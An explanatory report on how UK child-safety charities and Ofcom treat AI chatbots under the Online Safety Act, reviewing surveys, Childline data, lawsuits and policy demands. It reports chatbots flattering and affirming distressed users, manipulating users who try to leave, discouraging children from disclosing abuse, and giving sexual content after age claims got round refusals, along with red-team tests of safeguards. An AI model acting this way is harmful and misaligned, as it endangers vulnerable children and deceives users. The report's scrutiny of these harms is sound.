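# UK child-safety charities and the regulation of AI chatbots: the Molly Rose Foundation, the NSPCC and Internet Matters

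## Who are the charities, and why did the Online Safety Act leave chatbots in doubt?

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the UK law that makes certain online services assess and reduce risks to their users, especially children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and writes its codes of practice. Parliament passed the Act nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT, but designed it around social media and search engines. AI chatbots are programs that generate replies in conversation, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. They fit the Act's categories badly, so some are covered, some are not, and lawyers disagree about others. Since 2024 several child-safety groups, mainly the Molly Rose Foundation, the NSPCC and Internet Matters, have argued that this leaves children exposed to suicide and self-harm content, sexualised conversation and emotional dependence.

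### The three groups

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in London, died in November 2017 after viewing thousands of social media posts about depression, self-harm and suicide. Good Law Project reported that the coroner at the 2022 inquest, Andrew Walker, declined to record suicide as the conclusion because he said it would not be safe. He attributed her death to self-harm while she was affected by depression and "the negative effects of online content". He said that content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He reasoned that the platforms' algorithms had produced "binge periods" of material, some of which Molly had never asked for, according to *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), published by the family's solicitors, Leigh Day. Two weeks later he recommended that the government consider an independent regulator and new legislation.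 His findings concerned posts on Instagram and Pinterest, not chatbots.

Molly's family, including her father, Ian Russell, set up the Molly Rose Foundation in 2018. Russell chairs it, unpaid. Andy Burrows, who had earlier run the NSPCC's policy work on child safety online, became its first chief executive in August 2024. Three of the five leaders on the foundation's *Our People* page once worked for the NSPCC. The foundation gives out cards telling young people where to find help, trains parents and professionals, and lobbies for tougher regulation. It treats chatbots as a suicide-prevention issue. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), its response to a government consultation, lists chatbots as one of three drivers of online suicide and self-harm risk, along with harmful posts and offenders who coerce children into hurting themselves. The foundation is particularly worried that chatbots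 tend to affirm what users tell them, including suicidal thoughts.

The foundation's funding is partly secret. Civil Society's *£2m income spike for online safety charity after reports of gifts* (2025) reports that its donations and legacies rose from £88,700 in 2023 to £2.15 million in 2024, almost all of it grants. The foundation names some donors, including the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, but that grant of about $86,500 is far too small to explain the rise. Other donors are anonymous. In *Meta and Pinterest make secret donation to Molly Russell charity*, the BBC says it understands that they include Pinterest and Meta, the owner of Instagram, and that none of the money went to the Russell family. Neither company would comment. If the BBC is right, Meta is helping to pay for an organisation that urged Ofcom to investigate Meta's own chatbots in September 2025. This suggests that the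 money probably did not buy the foundation's silence, but it doesn't justify keeping the donors' names private.

The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC) is a much older and larger charity. It runs the Childline helpline and gets most of its money from public donations. It has campaigned for online safety law since 2018 and says its work led to the Act. It has since extended that campaign to chatbots, and now wants companies to build safety into "every device, platform, and AI tool".

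Internet Matters, a non-profit that advises parents, is the only one of the three founded by industry. The broadband companies BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media launched it in 2014. Its annual impact report, *Because children deserve a safe digital world* (2025), counts 18 partners, including Roblox, TikTok, Samsung and the games company EA, and describes joint research with members. On its website, Internet Matters has called its partners' "significant support and investment" critical to providing free advice. It also names Google and Meta, which both make chatbots, among the companies it works with. The current version of Internet Matters' *Our partners and supporters* puts more weight on "independent research" and lists as supporters Bark and Qustodio, which sell parental-monitoring apps, and Verifymy, which sells age checks.

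These sponsorships are relevant when Internet Matters recommends parental controls and age checks, as it does for chatbots, but they don't show that a sponsor has shaped a finding. Another British children's group, 5Rights, refuses all money from technology companies, according to its *Transparency* page.

Internet Matters turned its attention to chatbots because children had started using them. Its chief executives wrote in the foreword to *Me, myself and AI* (2025) that generative AI had moved onto the platforms children use every day. They argued that social media companies had added safeguards only after children came to harm, and that the same could happen with generative AI. They also wrote that how the Act would apply to chatbots "remains unclear".

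### What the Act covers

The Act does not regulate harmful words wherever they appear. It regulates three kinds of service, and a company has duties under it only if it runs one of them:

- A *user-to-user service* is one on which people can encounter content that other users made or shared. The possibility is enough; nobody has to have actually seen the content. Email, text messages and one-to-one calls are exempt.
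- A *search service* lets people search more than one website or database.
- A *service that publishes pornography*, as images, video or audio, must use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from it. That is essentially its only duty, unless it also belongs to one of the other two categories.

User-to-user and search services have two sets of duties. The illegal content duties require them to assess and reduce the risk that users of any age encounter content that amounts to a criminal offence. Companies had to complete their first assessments by mid-March 2025. The children's safety duties cover content that is legal but harmful to children, and Ofcom's codes for these duties took effect in July 2025. Material promoting suicide or self-harm is in the most serious category, "primary priority content", and a service that allows it must use age checks to stop children seeing it.

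The difference between illegal content and content harmful to children matters for chatbots. Whether something is a crime usually depends partly on what the person behind it intended or knew, and it is not obvious that a chatbot intends anything. The law firm Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) notes that the Act allows for a bot's output to amount to an offence, but does not say whose state of mind should count. If nobody's does, the content is not illegal and the service has no illegal content duty to act on it. The test for content harmful to children avoids this problem because it depends on the effect on the child, whoever or whatever produced the words. The children's safety duties are therefore a more reliable basis for dealing with a chatbot that encourages self-harm, provided the Act covers the service.

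### Autumn 2024: the imitations on Character.AI

The question became public through Character.AI, a companion app, meaning a chatbot service built for ongoing personal or role-play relationships with a character. Users can create and share characters. In October 2024 the *Telegraph* found chatbots there imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, a 16-year-old whom two teenagers had murdered in 2023. The company said users had made the chatbots and that it deleted them once alerted, according to the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*. Its terms already banned impersonation. Burrows said the episode showed why stronger regulation of "both AI and user-generated platforms" could not come soon enough. The NSPCC accused the company of pursuing "growth and profit at the expense of safety and decency", according to *'A gut punch'* (Carroll, 2024).

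Character.AI was already facing a lawsuit in the United States. Megan Garcia, from Florida, alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had taken his own life after becoming obsessed with one of its chatbots.

Ofcom responded on 8 November with its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), which referred to both episodes and set out which chatbots Ofcom thought the Act covered. Ofcom wrote that a service is user-to-user if people can share a chatbot's output with other users, for instance in a group chat, or create chatbots and make them available to others. Anything these user-made chatbots produce counts as "user-generated content". AI tools that search more than one website or database are search services, including standalone products that bring in live web results. Tools that can generate pornography need age checks.

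On this reading, the Act clearly covered the service hosting the imitations, since one user had made them and others could talk to them. Ofcom did not address whether an imitation of a dead child is itself illegal, or harmful to children in the Act's sense. It also did not spell out which chatbots the Act did not cover.

### One reply from three chatbots

Suppose that in late 2025 a 14-year-old tells a chatbot about self-harm, and the reply encourages it. The wording of the reply is the same each time, and only the kind of chatbot changes. On Ofcom's reading, the law gave these results:

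| Source of the reply | Type of service | Illegal content duties | Children's safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A character that another user made and shared on a companion app | User-to-user | Apply, if the reply amounts to an offence | Apply |
| (b) A chatbot that searches the web | Search | Apply, if the reply amounts to an offence | Apply |
| (c) A standalone chatbot | None | Do not apply | Do not apply |

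In case (a) the company must assess the risk of such replies, take proportionate steps to reduce it and give users an easy way to report them. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, the legal scholar Rei-Anderson (2026) doubts that these duties cover the replies themselves. The Act defines user-generated content as content that another user may encounter. The character is public, but only the child sees what it says in a private chat.

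Ofcom's reading has a plausible defence. The Act's definition includes content that a user generates through "software or an automated tool", and Winston Taylor takes this to cover chatbots that someone uses but does not control. Ofcom's reading holds if the person who made the character counts as the user who generated the reply, because the child is then another user who encounters it. It fails if the child is the only user involved. The Act's wording does not clearly settle which is the case.

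The answer also depends on who made the character. According to Winston Taylor's analysis, if the company made it, its output is not user-generated content, even when the chatbot is part of a social network that the Act clearly regulates. A child could receive the same reply from an app's built-in assistant as from a user-made character, but the app's duties to act on harmful content might not cover the assistant's reply.

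Case (b) has a similar weakness. A search service's duties concern what people encounter in search results. Rei-Anderson takes this to mean that the duties cover, at most, what the chatbot finds by searching, and not what its model composes. They may not cover even that, because the Act refers to a search request "made by the user", and here the chatbot does the searching. Winston Taylor's lawyers read the same definition more broadly: results are whatever the search engine presents in response to a request, and need not be copies of other people's pages. But they note that a chatbot company may be using someone else's search engine, and that it is unclear whether this makes the company a provider of search or only a customer. ChatGPT and several other mainstream chatbots could search the web by this time, so these questions affect some of the most widely used products. If the narrower reading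 is correct, protection could depend on whether the chatbot ran a search before it answered.

In case (c), no other user can encounter the reply, the chatbot searches nothing, and it cannot produce pornography. The service therefore belongs to none of the three categories, however dangerous the reply is. Winston Taylor's example is Replika, an app on which a person talks to an AI companion that nobody else interacts with. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply, but the Online Safety Act gives the provider no duty to assess or reduce the risk to children.

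On 18 December 2025, Ofcom acknowledged in *AI chatbots and online regulation*, an explainer for the public, that the Act does not cover a chatbot that meets all three of these conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Ofcom added that it could act only on harms the Act covers, and that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament.

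Adding standalone chatbots to the list of regulated services would remove the anomaly in case (c), but Rei-Anderson argues that the problem is more fundamental. Parliament wrote the Act to limit the spread of content. When a user-to-user service assesses its risks, for example, it must consider how "easily, quickly and widely" content may spread, but a private reply to one child does not spread. A chatbot can also do harm without producing any message that is illegal or that the Act classes as harmful. A child could grow dependent on a companion app over months of conversation in which each reply looks harmless on its own.

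## What have the charities found about chatbots and children, and how strong is the evidence?

Most British children now use chatbots. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. Of the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). The figure for adults is about two-thirds, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November. Just over half of the children who used chatbots used them for schoolwork, and 9% for company or someone to talk to. A Bengali-language report by the news site bdnews24 (2026) adds that 35% of child users talked to one every day and that just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had role-played with one.

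On the same day, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions. According to Children of the Digital Age, the paper looks beyond single harmful messages to the slower problem of a chatbot that is always attentive, remembers earlier conversations and keeps offering reassurance. No one yet knows how often children come to depend on such a chatbot, or what happens to them if they do.

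### Internet Matters' study

The fullest British study by any of the three charities is Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI*, from July 2025. The charity surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 and 2,000 parents, held focus groups with 27 teenagers who regularly used chatbots, and interviewed four experts. Its researchers also posed as two children, a 12-year-old boy pretending to be 14 and a 15-year-old girl. They talked to ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI every day for 17 days, using prompts that a child counsellor helped prepare.

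In the survey, 64% of children had used a chatbot at some point. Sixteen months later, Ofcom asked only about the previous six months and got a higher figure, so use has almost certainly grown. Even among 9- to 12-year-olds, 58% had used one, although most of the services set a minimum age of 13.

Schoolwork was the most common reason for using a chatbot (42% of users). Almost a quarter had asked for advice, 6% had wanted a friend and 3% had wanted "emotional help or therapy". Forty per cent had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice, and 36% were unsure whether they should have any.

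The finding campaigners quote most often is about vulnerable children. Internet Matters counts children as vulnerable if they receive special educational needs support, have a formal plan for such support, or have a health condition that needs professional help. Of these children, 26% said they would rather talk to a chatbot than a real person, compared with 12% of other children. They were also more likely to say they used chatbots because they had no one else to speak to (23% against 9%) and to have used Character.AI (17% against 6%).

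These percentages are based on few children. The chart with the 26% figure gives its base as 188 vulnerable children who had used a chatbot, but 188 is the number of vulnerable children in the whole survey, and only 133 of them had used one. The 26% therefore represents between 35 and 49 children. Even on the smaller base, a gap of 14 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 19% to 33%. The Molly Rose Foundation repeats the figure as 26% of all vulnerable children. If only chatbot users answered the question, the share of all vulnerable children is nearer 18%.

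In the user testing, My AI gave a tester posing as a 15-year-old a sexually explicit answer on one occasion and at first refused the same request on another. ChatGPT refused to answer a similar question until the tester said she had just turned 16. A Character.AI chatbot began giving advice on rapid weight loss before a filter stopped it, and then criticised the filter. None of the three services checked ages beyond asking for a date of birth. ChatGPT did, however, link to Childline when the tester asked where to get help with restrictive eating.

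### How many children turn to chatbots for emotional support?

The NSPCC's evidence comes from Childline. Bancroft (2025), in *Criminals using AI images to extort children, new NSPCC chief says*, reported that the helpline had recorded 178 counselling sessions mentioning AI-related phrases in the previous year. That figure includes any mention of AI, from a boy blackmailed with a faked nude image to a child who talks to an AI therapist, so it is not a count of children harmed by chatbots. The NSPCC (2024) had earlier noted that most mentions of AI concerned abuse images, and that the few children who brought up ChatGPT usually wanted information or reassurance about something they had seen online.

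Between April and September 2025, Childline held 367 counselling sessions in which AI came up, more than four times as many as in the same months of 2024, according to Martin (2026), in *Children Are Turning To AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support*. Just over half, 191, were about wellbeing, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and the use of chatbots for support. But AI came up in fewer than one in 200 of all Childline sessions, if the total continued at its 2024/25 rate. NSPCC's *More than half of all Childline counselling sessions support children* gives 82,882 mental health sessions for that year, or 52% of the total, which implies about 159,000 sessions in all.

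The children's accounts to counsellors are more informative than the number of children who gave them. Some had asked chatbots to rate their looks or "diagnose" an eating disorder. Others said chatbots had discouraged them from telling a trusted adult about abuse, or had told them that what happened was not abuse. Unlike staged tests, these accounts come from real children, but nobody outside Childline can check them.

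The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, found a much larger number. It surveyed nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, and *AI and Teenagers* reports that one in four had used a chatbot for mental health support. In the United States, RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar share, up from 13.1% a year earlier. But Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) describes another study in England that put the share at nearly 3%.

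| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Endowment Fund | Ages 13–17, England and Wales | Using a chatbot for mental health support | 25% |
| RAND | Ages 12–21, United States | Using one for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Ofcom | Chatbot users aged 8–17, UK | Using one for company or someone to talk to | 9% |
| Internet Matters | Chatbot users aged 9–17, UK | Wanting "emotional help or therapy" | 3% |
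| Study described by Sandle | Adolescents, England | Using one for mental health support | Nearly 3% |

Age explains part of the spread, and the questions' wording probably does too. A teenager who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam might say yes to RAND's question and no to Internet Matters'. The 25% is a fair estimate of how many teenagers have ever tried this, but a poor estimate of how many rely on it.

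### How a chatbot might cause harm

The Molly Rose Foundation worries most that chatbots agree too readily with children. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A chatbot trained this way can go along with a child who is wrong or in danger. If the child expresses hopelessness, it may confirm the feeling instead of challenging it as a friend would. The tendency itself is well established. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot too agreeable.

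There is much less evidence that chatbots worsen suicidal thinking in children by agreeing with them. The Molly Rose Foundation states that chatbots "consistently" affirm users in ways that can reinforce suicidal thoughts. Its source, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, is about how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. For its claim that chatbots have affirmed the impulses of teenagers in crisis, with tragic results, the foundation cites an essay by the journalist Laura Reiley about her daughter, who was 29. It also cites Nomisha Kurian of the University of Cambridge, who argues that chatbots handle emotional and unpredictable conversation badly and that children are especially likely to trust them. Her argument is a reasonable account of how harm could happen. The foundation may well be right that agreement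 is harmful, but these sources don't establish it.

A second concern is that safeguards weaken in long conversations. Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and suggest sources of help. But each reply also depends on everything said earlier in the conversation, and after hundreds of messages this can lead the chatbot to depart from its training. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

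The best-known test of those safeguards is *Fake Friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use and sent each one to ChatGPT's model 20 times. They judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. The safeguards failed often, but the requests were short, so the test is weak evidence about long conversations. The researchers also chose the prompts to probe for failures, so the 53% does not measure how likely a child who uses ChatGPT is to get a harmful answer.

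The group repeated the exercise when OpenAI released GPT-5. The new model gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts, and its predecessor to 52. A difference of 11 answers is weak evidence that the new model was worse, but the result shows that it had not solved the problem. The foundation cites this second test and notes that failures were particularly likely after several exchanges, which is more relevant to the concern about long conversations. It also cites Schoene and Canca (2025), who got chatbots to drop their safeguards on suicide and self-harm.

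By contrast, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI and the campaigners used different prompts and standards. OpenAI has since released several newer models, and none of these tests measures what a child would encounter today.

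The third concern is design that keeps people talking. For the De Freitas paper, researchers examined 1,200 real goodbyes on popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the app replied manipulatively, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with about 3,300 US adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, but the comparison was with people who had said goodbye and had little reason to write again. Participants stayed more out of curiosity or annoyance than enjoyment. One app in the study never used these tactics, so companies can evidently do without them.

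The experiments are good evidence that manipulative farewells work on adults. They may work better on children, who find it harder to resist impulses, but the experiments did not test that. The foundation nevertheless cites the same paper as evidence that children spend long periods on companion apps. For teenagers, it relies on a study by Namvarpour and colleagues (2025) of Reddit posts in which young people described lost sleep, trouble at school and strained relationships. People who post about overusing an app are the most likely to have a problem with it, so the study shows what dependence can look like but can't establish how common it is.

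The foundation calls these tactics "deliberate design choices" and points to an OpenAI target of raising daily users by 5%. But many companies want more daily users, and OpenAI's target isn't evidence of how other companies' companion apps respond when users say goodbye. The one app that avoided the tactics is better support for the foundation's point, because it shows that they are avoidable.

### The lawsuits

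Families in the United States have sued over several deaths. Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI over her son's death was the first to attract wide attention. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Because of the settlement, no court will decide whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

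The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that over several months ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still say dangerous things in between. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, but six of them concerned adults. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), by October 2026 the company faced more than a dozen private suits, as well as suits by nine states alleging, among other things, that it misled the public about how safe ChatGPT was for children.

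According to Internet Matters, an MP told Parliament about a constituent whose 12-year-old son had allegedly been groomed by a Character.AI chatbot.

Cases like these could provide the strongest evidence, because the full record of a conversation shows what the chatbot said, when, and what the child wrote next. So far the public has mostly seen extracts that each side chose to release. Even with a complete record, it would be hard to tell whether a teenager who was already in distress would have died anyway.

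The companies have since changed their products. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, two months after Internet Matters reported that ChatGPT had none. OpenAI told Martin that it now also estimates users' ages and applies "teen safeguards by default" to anyone it thinks is probably under 18. All of these measures depend on identifying children correctly, and one 14-year-old in Internet Matters' focus groups had already got round Character.AI's restrictions by opening a new account with his mother's age.

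### Do chatbots cause the harm?

The foundation's own research is of limited help here because most of it concerns social media. For *Pervasive by Design* (2025), its researchers set up accounts as a 15-year-old girl and engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. Of the videos Instagram Reels then recommended, 97% were potentially harmful. The foundation's survey of 1,897 teenagers also asked about social media. These results don't apply to chatbots, because social media platforms push posts at children who may not have asked for them, while a chatbot mostly responds to what a child types. The foundation also opens its discussion of risks from social media, games, messaging and chatbots with a finding that 24% of young people who died by suicide had used the internet in a suicide-related way, but the study behind it was done before ChatGPT existed.

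Surveys have a different weakness, which is that they cannot show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Internet Matters found that vulnerable children were four times as likely as others to use a chatbot because they wanted a friend. Chatbots may draw these children away from other people, or children who are already lonely may turn to chatbots for company. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study with the same problem, which covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, yet about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same children over time and measure how they were doing before they started using chatbots.

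The foundation accepts that evidence on some of these harms is still developing but argues that this should not delay action. This is clearly right for some harms, such as a chatbot giving sexual material to a user who has said she is 15. A staged test is enough to prove that this happened, and nobody needs a study of cause and effect to object to it. The case for acting on emotional dependence, however, rests on long-term effects that no one has yet measured in children.

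Any restriction would also deprive children of some benefits. In Internet Matters' survey, 69% of users aged 13 to 17 had learned something new from a chatbot. Teenagers in the focus groups practised Spanish with one when nobody at home spoke it, or got sensible advice on exam stress. In the RAND study, 92% of those who had asked for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful, according to HealthDay (2026), although 63% had told no one they were doing it. Users' ratings are a weak test of advice from a product that tends to agree with them. Still, some of these children may have no better source of help: Connie Muttock of the Centre for Young Lives, a think tank, told Martin that 55% of children who need mental health treatment do not get it.

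The study that Sandle describes found that chatbots mostly add to human help rather than replace it, though marginalised and vulnerable young people used them more. The Youth Endowment Fund's researchers found that children without in-person professional help were more likely than others to seek support online, according to NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). If those children are on waiting lists, taking chatbots away would not get them professional help any sooner.

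## What do the charities want, and where do they disagree?

All three charities want companies to make chatbots safe for children, and want the law to compel those that won't. None wants to keep children off chatbots permanently, but they disagree about what should happen until chatbots are safe. The Molly Rose Foundation would bar under-16s from chatbots as companies now design them, which is more than the NSPCC or Internet Matters has called for.

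### The complaints to Ofcom

In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in romantic and sexual role-play with users, including children. Meta called the newspaper's tests manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products. Burrows called Ofcom's response to chatbots "muddled and confused", according to The Independent's *Regulation of AI chatbots is ‘muddled and confused’, charity warns*. He complained that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether a chatbot could trigger the illegal content duties at all, and said it should explain how to close any loopholes in the Act.

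At about the same time, Ofcom's Mark Bunting told MPs he thought the Act covered companion characters only in some circumstances, and that merely chatting with a chatbot was probably outside it. Ofcom took another eight months to publish its explainer on the gap. The Molly Rose Foundation's *A roadmap for a better online future* (2026) claims that Ofcom told the charity in discussions that it wanted to maintain "tactical ambiguity" about the Act's reach. There is a case for that, because companies have less reason to cooperate with a regulator that has publicly disclaimed power over them. But the ambiguity also made it harder for Parliament to see that the law needed changing.

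In June 2025, the Molly Rose Foundation, the NSPCC and other groups complained in a letter to Ofcom about Meta's reported plan to rely on AI to assess risks. Meta denied using AI to make decisions about risk, and Ofcom said it was reviewing the letter (Figueiredo, 2025, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern*).

In August, Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that had allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta conceded they were a mistake and announced interim changes for teenagers. On 5 September, in the Molly Rose Foundation's *Meta’s AI products and compliance with the Online Safety Act* (2025), Burrows asked Ofcom to consider a formal investigation. He noted that Meta had to finish assessing the risks to children by 24 July, yet policies it now called an error had stayed in force for several weeks afterwards. A "suitable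 and sufficient" assessment, he argued, would have caught a risk that Meta was now rushing to fix.

This is a strong criticism of Meta's conduct but a weaker legal argument. Replies from a chatbot that Meta built may not count as user-generated content, so the Act's duties may not have covered them. In April, Burrows had accused Ofcom of dodging that kind of question, but he did not address it in his letter.

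Ofcom does not appear to have replied in public. It had not opened an investigation into Meta by May 2026, when the Molly Rose Foundation noted that X was the only platform of that size Ofcom had investigated under the Act.

### What each group asks for

The NSPCC was early to ask for a new law on generative AI. In January 2025 it published *Viewing Generative AI and children's safety in the round* (2025), which drew on research by the consultancy AWO. The charity called for a statutory duty of care (a general legal obligation to protect children from foreseeable harm) in place of a list of prohibited content. It also wanted ministers to slow down their AI plans until that duty was in place (NSPCC, *Over three quarters of the UK public want child safety checks*, 2025). According to the NWG Network, the charity's other proposals included removing child abuse images from training data and assessing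 models' risks before release.

In 2026, after Parliament had outlawed AI tools designed to produce child abuse images, the NSPCC's chief executive, Chris Sherwood, argued in The House that the UK "cannot regulate AI only at the point where it becomes criminal". His article, *Children must not be collateral damage in the race to AI*, described a 16-year-old boy who told Childline that his father was violent. The boy had asked a chatbot for advice, and it had told him to avoid provoking his father. Sherwood wrote that it should have directed him to confidential help. The example supports his argument because the advice was dangerous but almost certainly not illegal, and it does not fit easily into the Act's list of content harmful to children. Sherwood asked for a "regulatory framework" to deal with such harms but did not set out its rules.

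Internet Matters has been more specific about how chatbots should be designed. Its July 2025 report recommended filters that vary with age, so that a seven-year-old and a 17-year-old get different information, and links to British sources of help when a child raises a sensitive subject. Parents would get summaries of their child's use, time limits and perhaps an alert when the child asked about something worrying. The charity asked ministers to require strong age checks on chatbots not built for children, clarify how the Act applies and consider a new AI law. It also wanted the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, to enforce its existing children's code against chatbot companies.

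Internet Matters (2026) wanted rules for emotionally responsive conversation, companion features and characters made by users. These rules would go beyond parental controls, which do little for a child whose parents never turn them on.

The Molly Rose Foundation has hardened its demands. In its February 2026 roadmap, it asked the government to confirm that the Online Safety Act covers AI chatbots and to apply the illegal content duties to their output. It wanted chatbots with human personas placed in Category 1, the Act's top tier, which carries extra duties. Ofcom has so far reserved that tier for services above a certain size. The foundation also wanted under-16s kept off these chatbots until the company had shown that the chatbots were safe.

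By May, in its response to the government's consultation, the Molly Rose Foundation was proposing a "conditional ban" on AI chatbots in general for under-16s. Companies could still offer children a "walled garden" version that met conditions including these:

- The chatbot has no human-like characteristics, and its design minimises the risk of unhealthy attachment.
- It does not prompt children to keep talking.
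- It restricts replies about mental health, self-harm and suicide, except in clearly defined therapeutic uses.
- It has passed safety tests, can recall earlier conversations and follows strict criteria for referring a child to help.
- The company keeps conversations so that investigators can see them.

In February a company could have offered children a chatbot with a human persona if it proved the persona safe, but the May conditions would require it to remove the persona. Some of the conditions are also in tension with each other. A chatbot that remembers last week's conversation can more easily detect that a child is getting worse, but memory also helps make it feel like a friend.

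The foundation presents the conditional ban as a stopgap until the government strengthens the Act's duties to assess and reduce risk and requires product testing. One amendment it wants immediately would end the "safe harbour", under which a company that follows Ofcom's codes counts as complying with the Act even if it cuts back other protections. Another would remove the requirement for measures in the codes to be "clear and detailed", which Ofcom says has limited what it can demand. A new Act would then add a duty of care, hold senior managers responsible and require Ofcom to measurably reduce children's exposure to harm.

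| Issue | Molly Rose Foundation | NSPCC | Internet Matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by the Act | Confirm that it covers AI chatbots | New duties for generative AI companies | Clarify how it applies; consider a new AI law |
| Content or design rules | Both, with more emphasis on design | Both: block illegal images and curb addictive design | Mainly design, with filters that vary by age |
| Age limits | No chatbots for under-16s unless they meet conditions | Enforce the minimum age of 13 on social media; no set age for chatbots | Age checks on chatbots not built for children; no new minimum age |
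| Testing before release | Companies must show that products are safe | Companies must assess models' risks | Companies should assess risks, pausing development where necessary |
| General duty of care | Yes, in a new Act | Yes, for generative AI companies | Not among its recommendations |
| Education for families | Digital literacy across the curriculum, with fines on companies helping to pay | Publishes advice for parents; not one of its three main demands in 2026 | AI literacy at every stage of school; guidance for parents |

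### Restricting features or banning social media

The Molly Rose Foundation's position on chatbots follows from its position on social media. It wants online services to have age ratings, as films do, based on what each service lets children do. A service with livestreaming or human-like chatbots would get a high rating, and one without them could admit younger users. Companies would then have a commercial reason to build safer versions. Australia's ban on under-16s having accounts on ten large platforms gives them no such reason, because it applies to those platforms however safe they become.

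The Molly Rose Foundation warned in *Calls for social media bans* (2026) that harm would move to services outside a ban. It pointed out that Australia's ban leaves out chatbots, and argued that a British ban would distract attention from them. It also warned that teenagers would face every risk at once when they turned 16, with little practice in handling it.

The foundation's best evidence is a poll of Australians aged 12 to 15 that it ran in March 2026. Of those who had previously held accounts on the banned platforms, 61% still had at least one. About 60% of those still using TikTok, Instagram or Snapchat said the platform had done nothing about their account. The foundation also cites researchers at the University of Chicago, who put compliance at 27% and estimated that about two-thirds of children would have to leave before staying off social media became normal.

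The poll shows that the ban was working badly after a few months, but it is weaker evidence against a ban that a regulator enforces properly. Some of its results favour the ban. Half of the children who had used the platforms were spending less time online, and most of those who had lost all their accounts reported better sleep, mental health and performance at school. On migration to other services, 43% were using gaming platforms more and 39% were using messaging services more. The foundation gives no equivalent figure for chatbots, so the idea that a ban would push children towards them is still a guess.

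The Australian experience also raises a problem for the foundation's own proposal, because a conditional ban on chatbots would depend on similar age checks and on a regulator that the foundation considers too timid to enforce a social media ban. The foundation wants Ofcom to set measurable standards for age checks and report every year on how many children evade them, but those measures would help a social media ban just as much. A better defence of the proposal may be that children stay on social media largely because their friends are there, which is not true of ChatGPT. That argument is harder to make for companion apps, where the child may be attached to the chatbot itself.

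At the start of 2026 the NSPCC, like the foundation, opposed a blanket ban on social media. Sherwood wrote that a ban "just doesn't stack up", because it would drive teenagers to riskier services and make them less likely to report abuse. On 16 February he said that a ban would be "better than nothing" if ministers did nothing else, according to the NSPCC's *Government must stand up to big tech*. When ministers announced a ban on 15 June, alongside limits on livestreaming and contact with strangers, he called it "a win for children and parents" in *Social media ban is a win for children and parents*. He also asked for robust age checks, enforcement and accountability for AI chatbots. The extra limits partly explain the change of tone, but Sherwood did not say whether he still worried that children would hide abuse for fear of getting into trouble.

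Internet Matters neither celebrated nor opposed the ban, but said it would need to cover the right services, use age checks that work and be monitored to see whether harm simply moved elsewhere. The children's charities Coram (2026) and Action for Children (2026) welcomed the decision, while the UK Safer Internet Centre (2026) doubted that a blanket ban would work by itself. Burrows predicted that the ban would fail and said the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had "abdicated responsibility", according to Campaign's *Social media ban for U16s ‘will fail’ says online safety advocate* (2026).

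Some supporters of a ban want a "ban plus", which would combine a ban on some platforms with tougher regulation of the rest. This would address much of the Molly Rose Foundation's argument about migration. The foundation replied in May that the government was still resisting a new Online Safety Act, so the country would probably get a ban without the tougher regulation.

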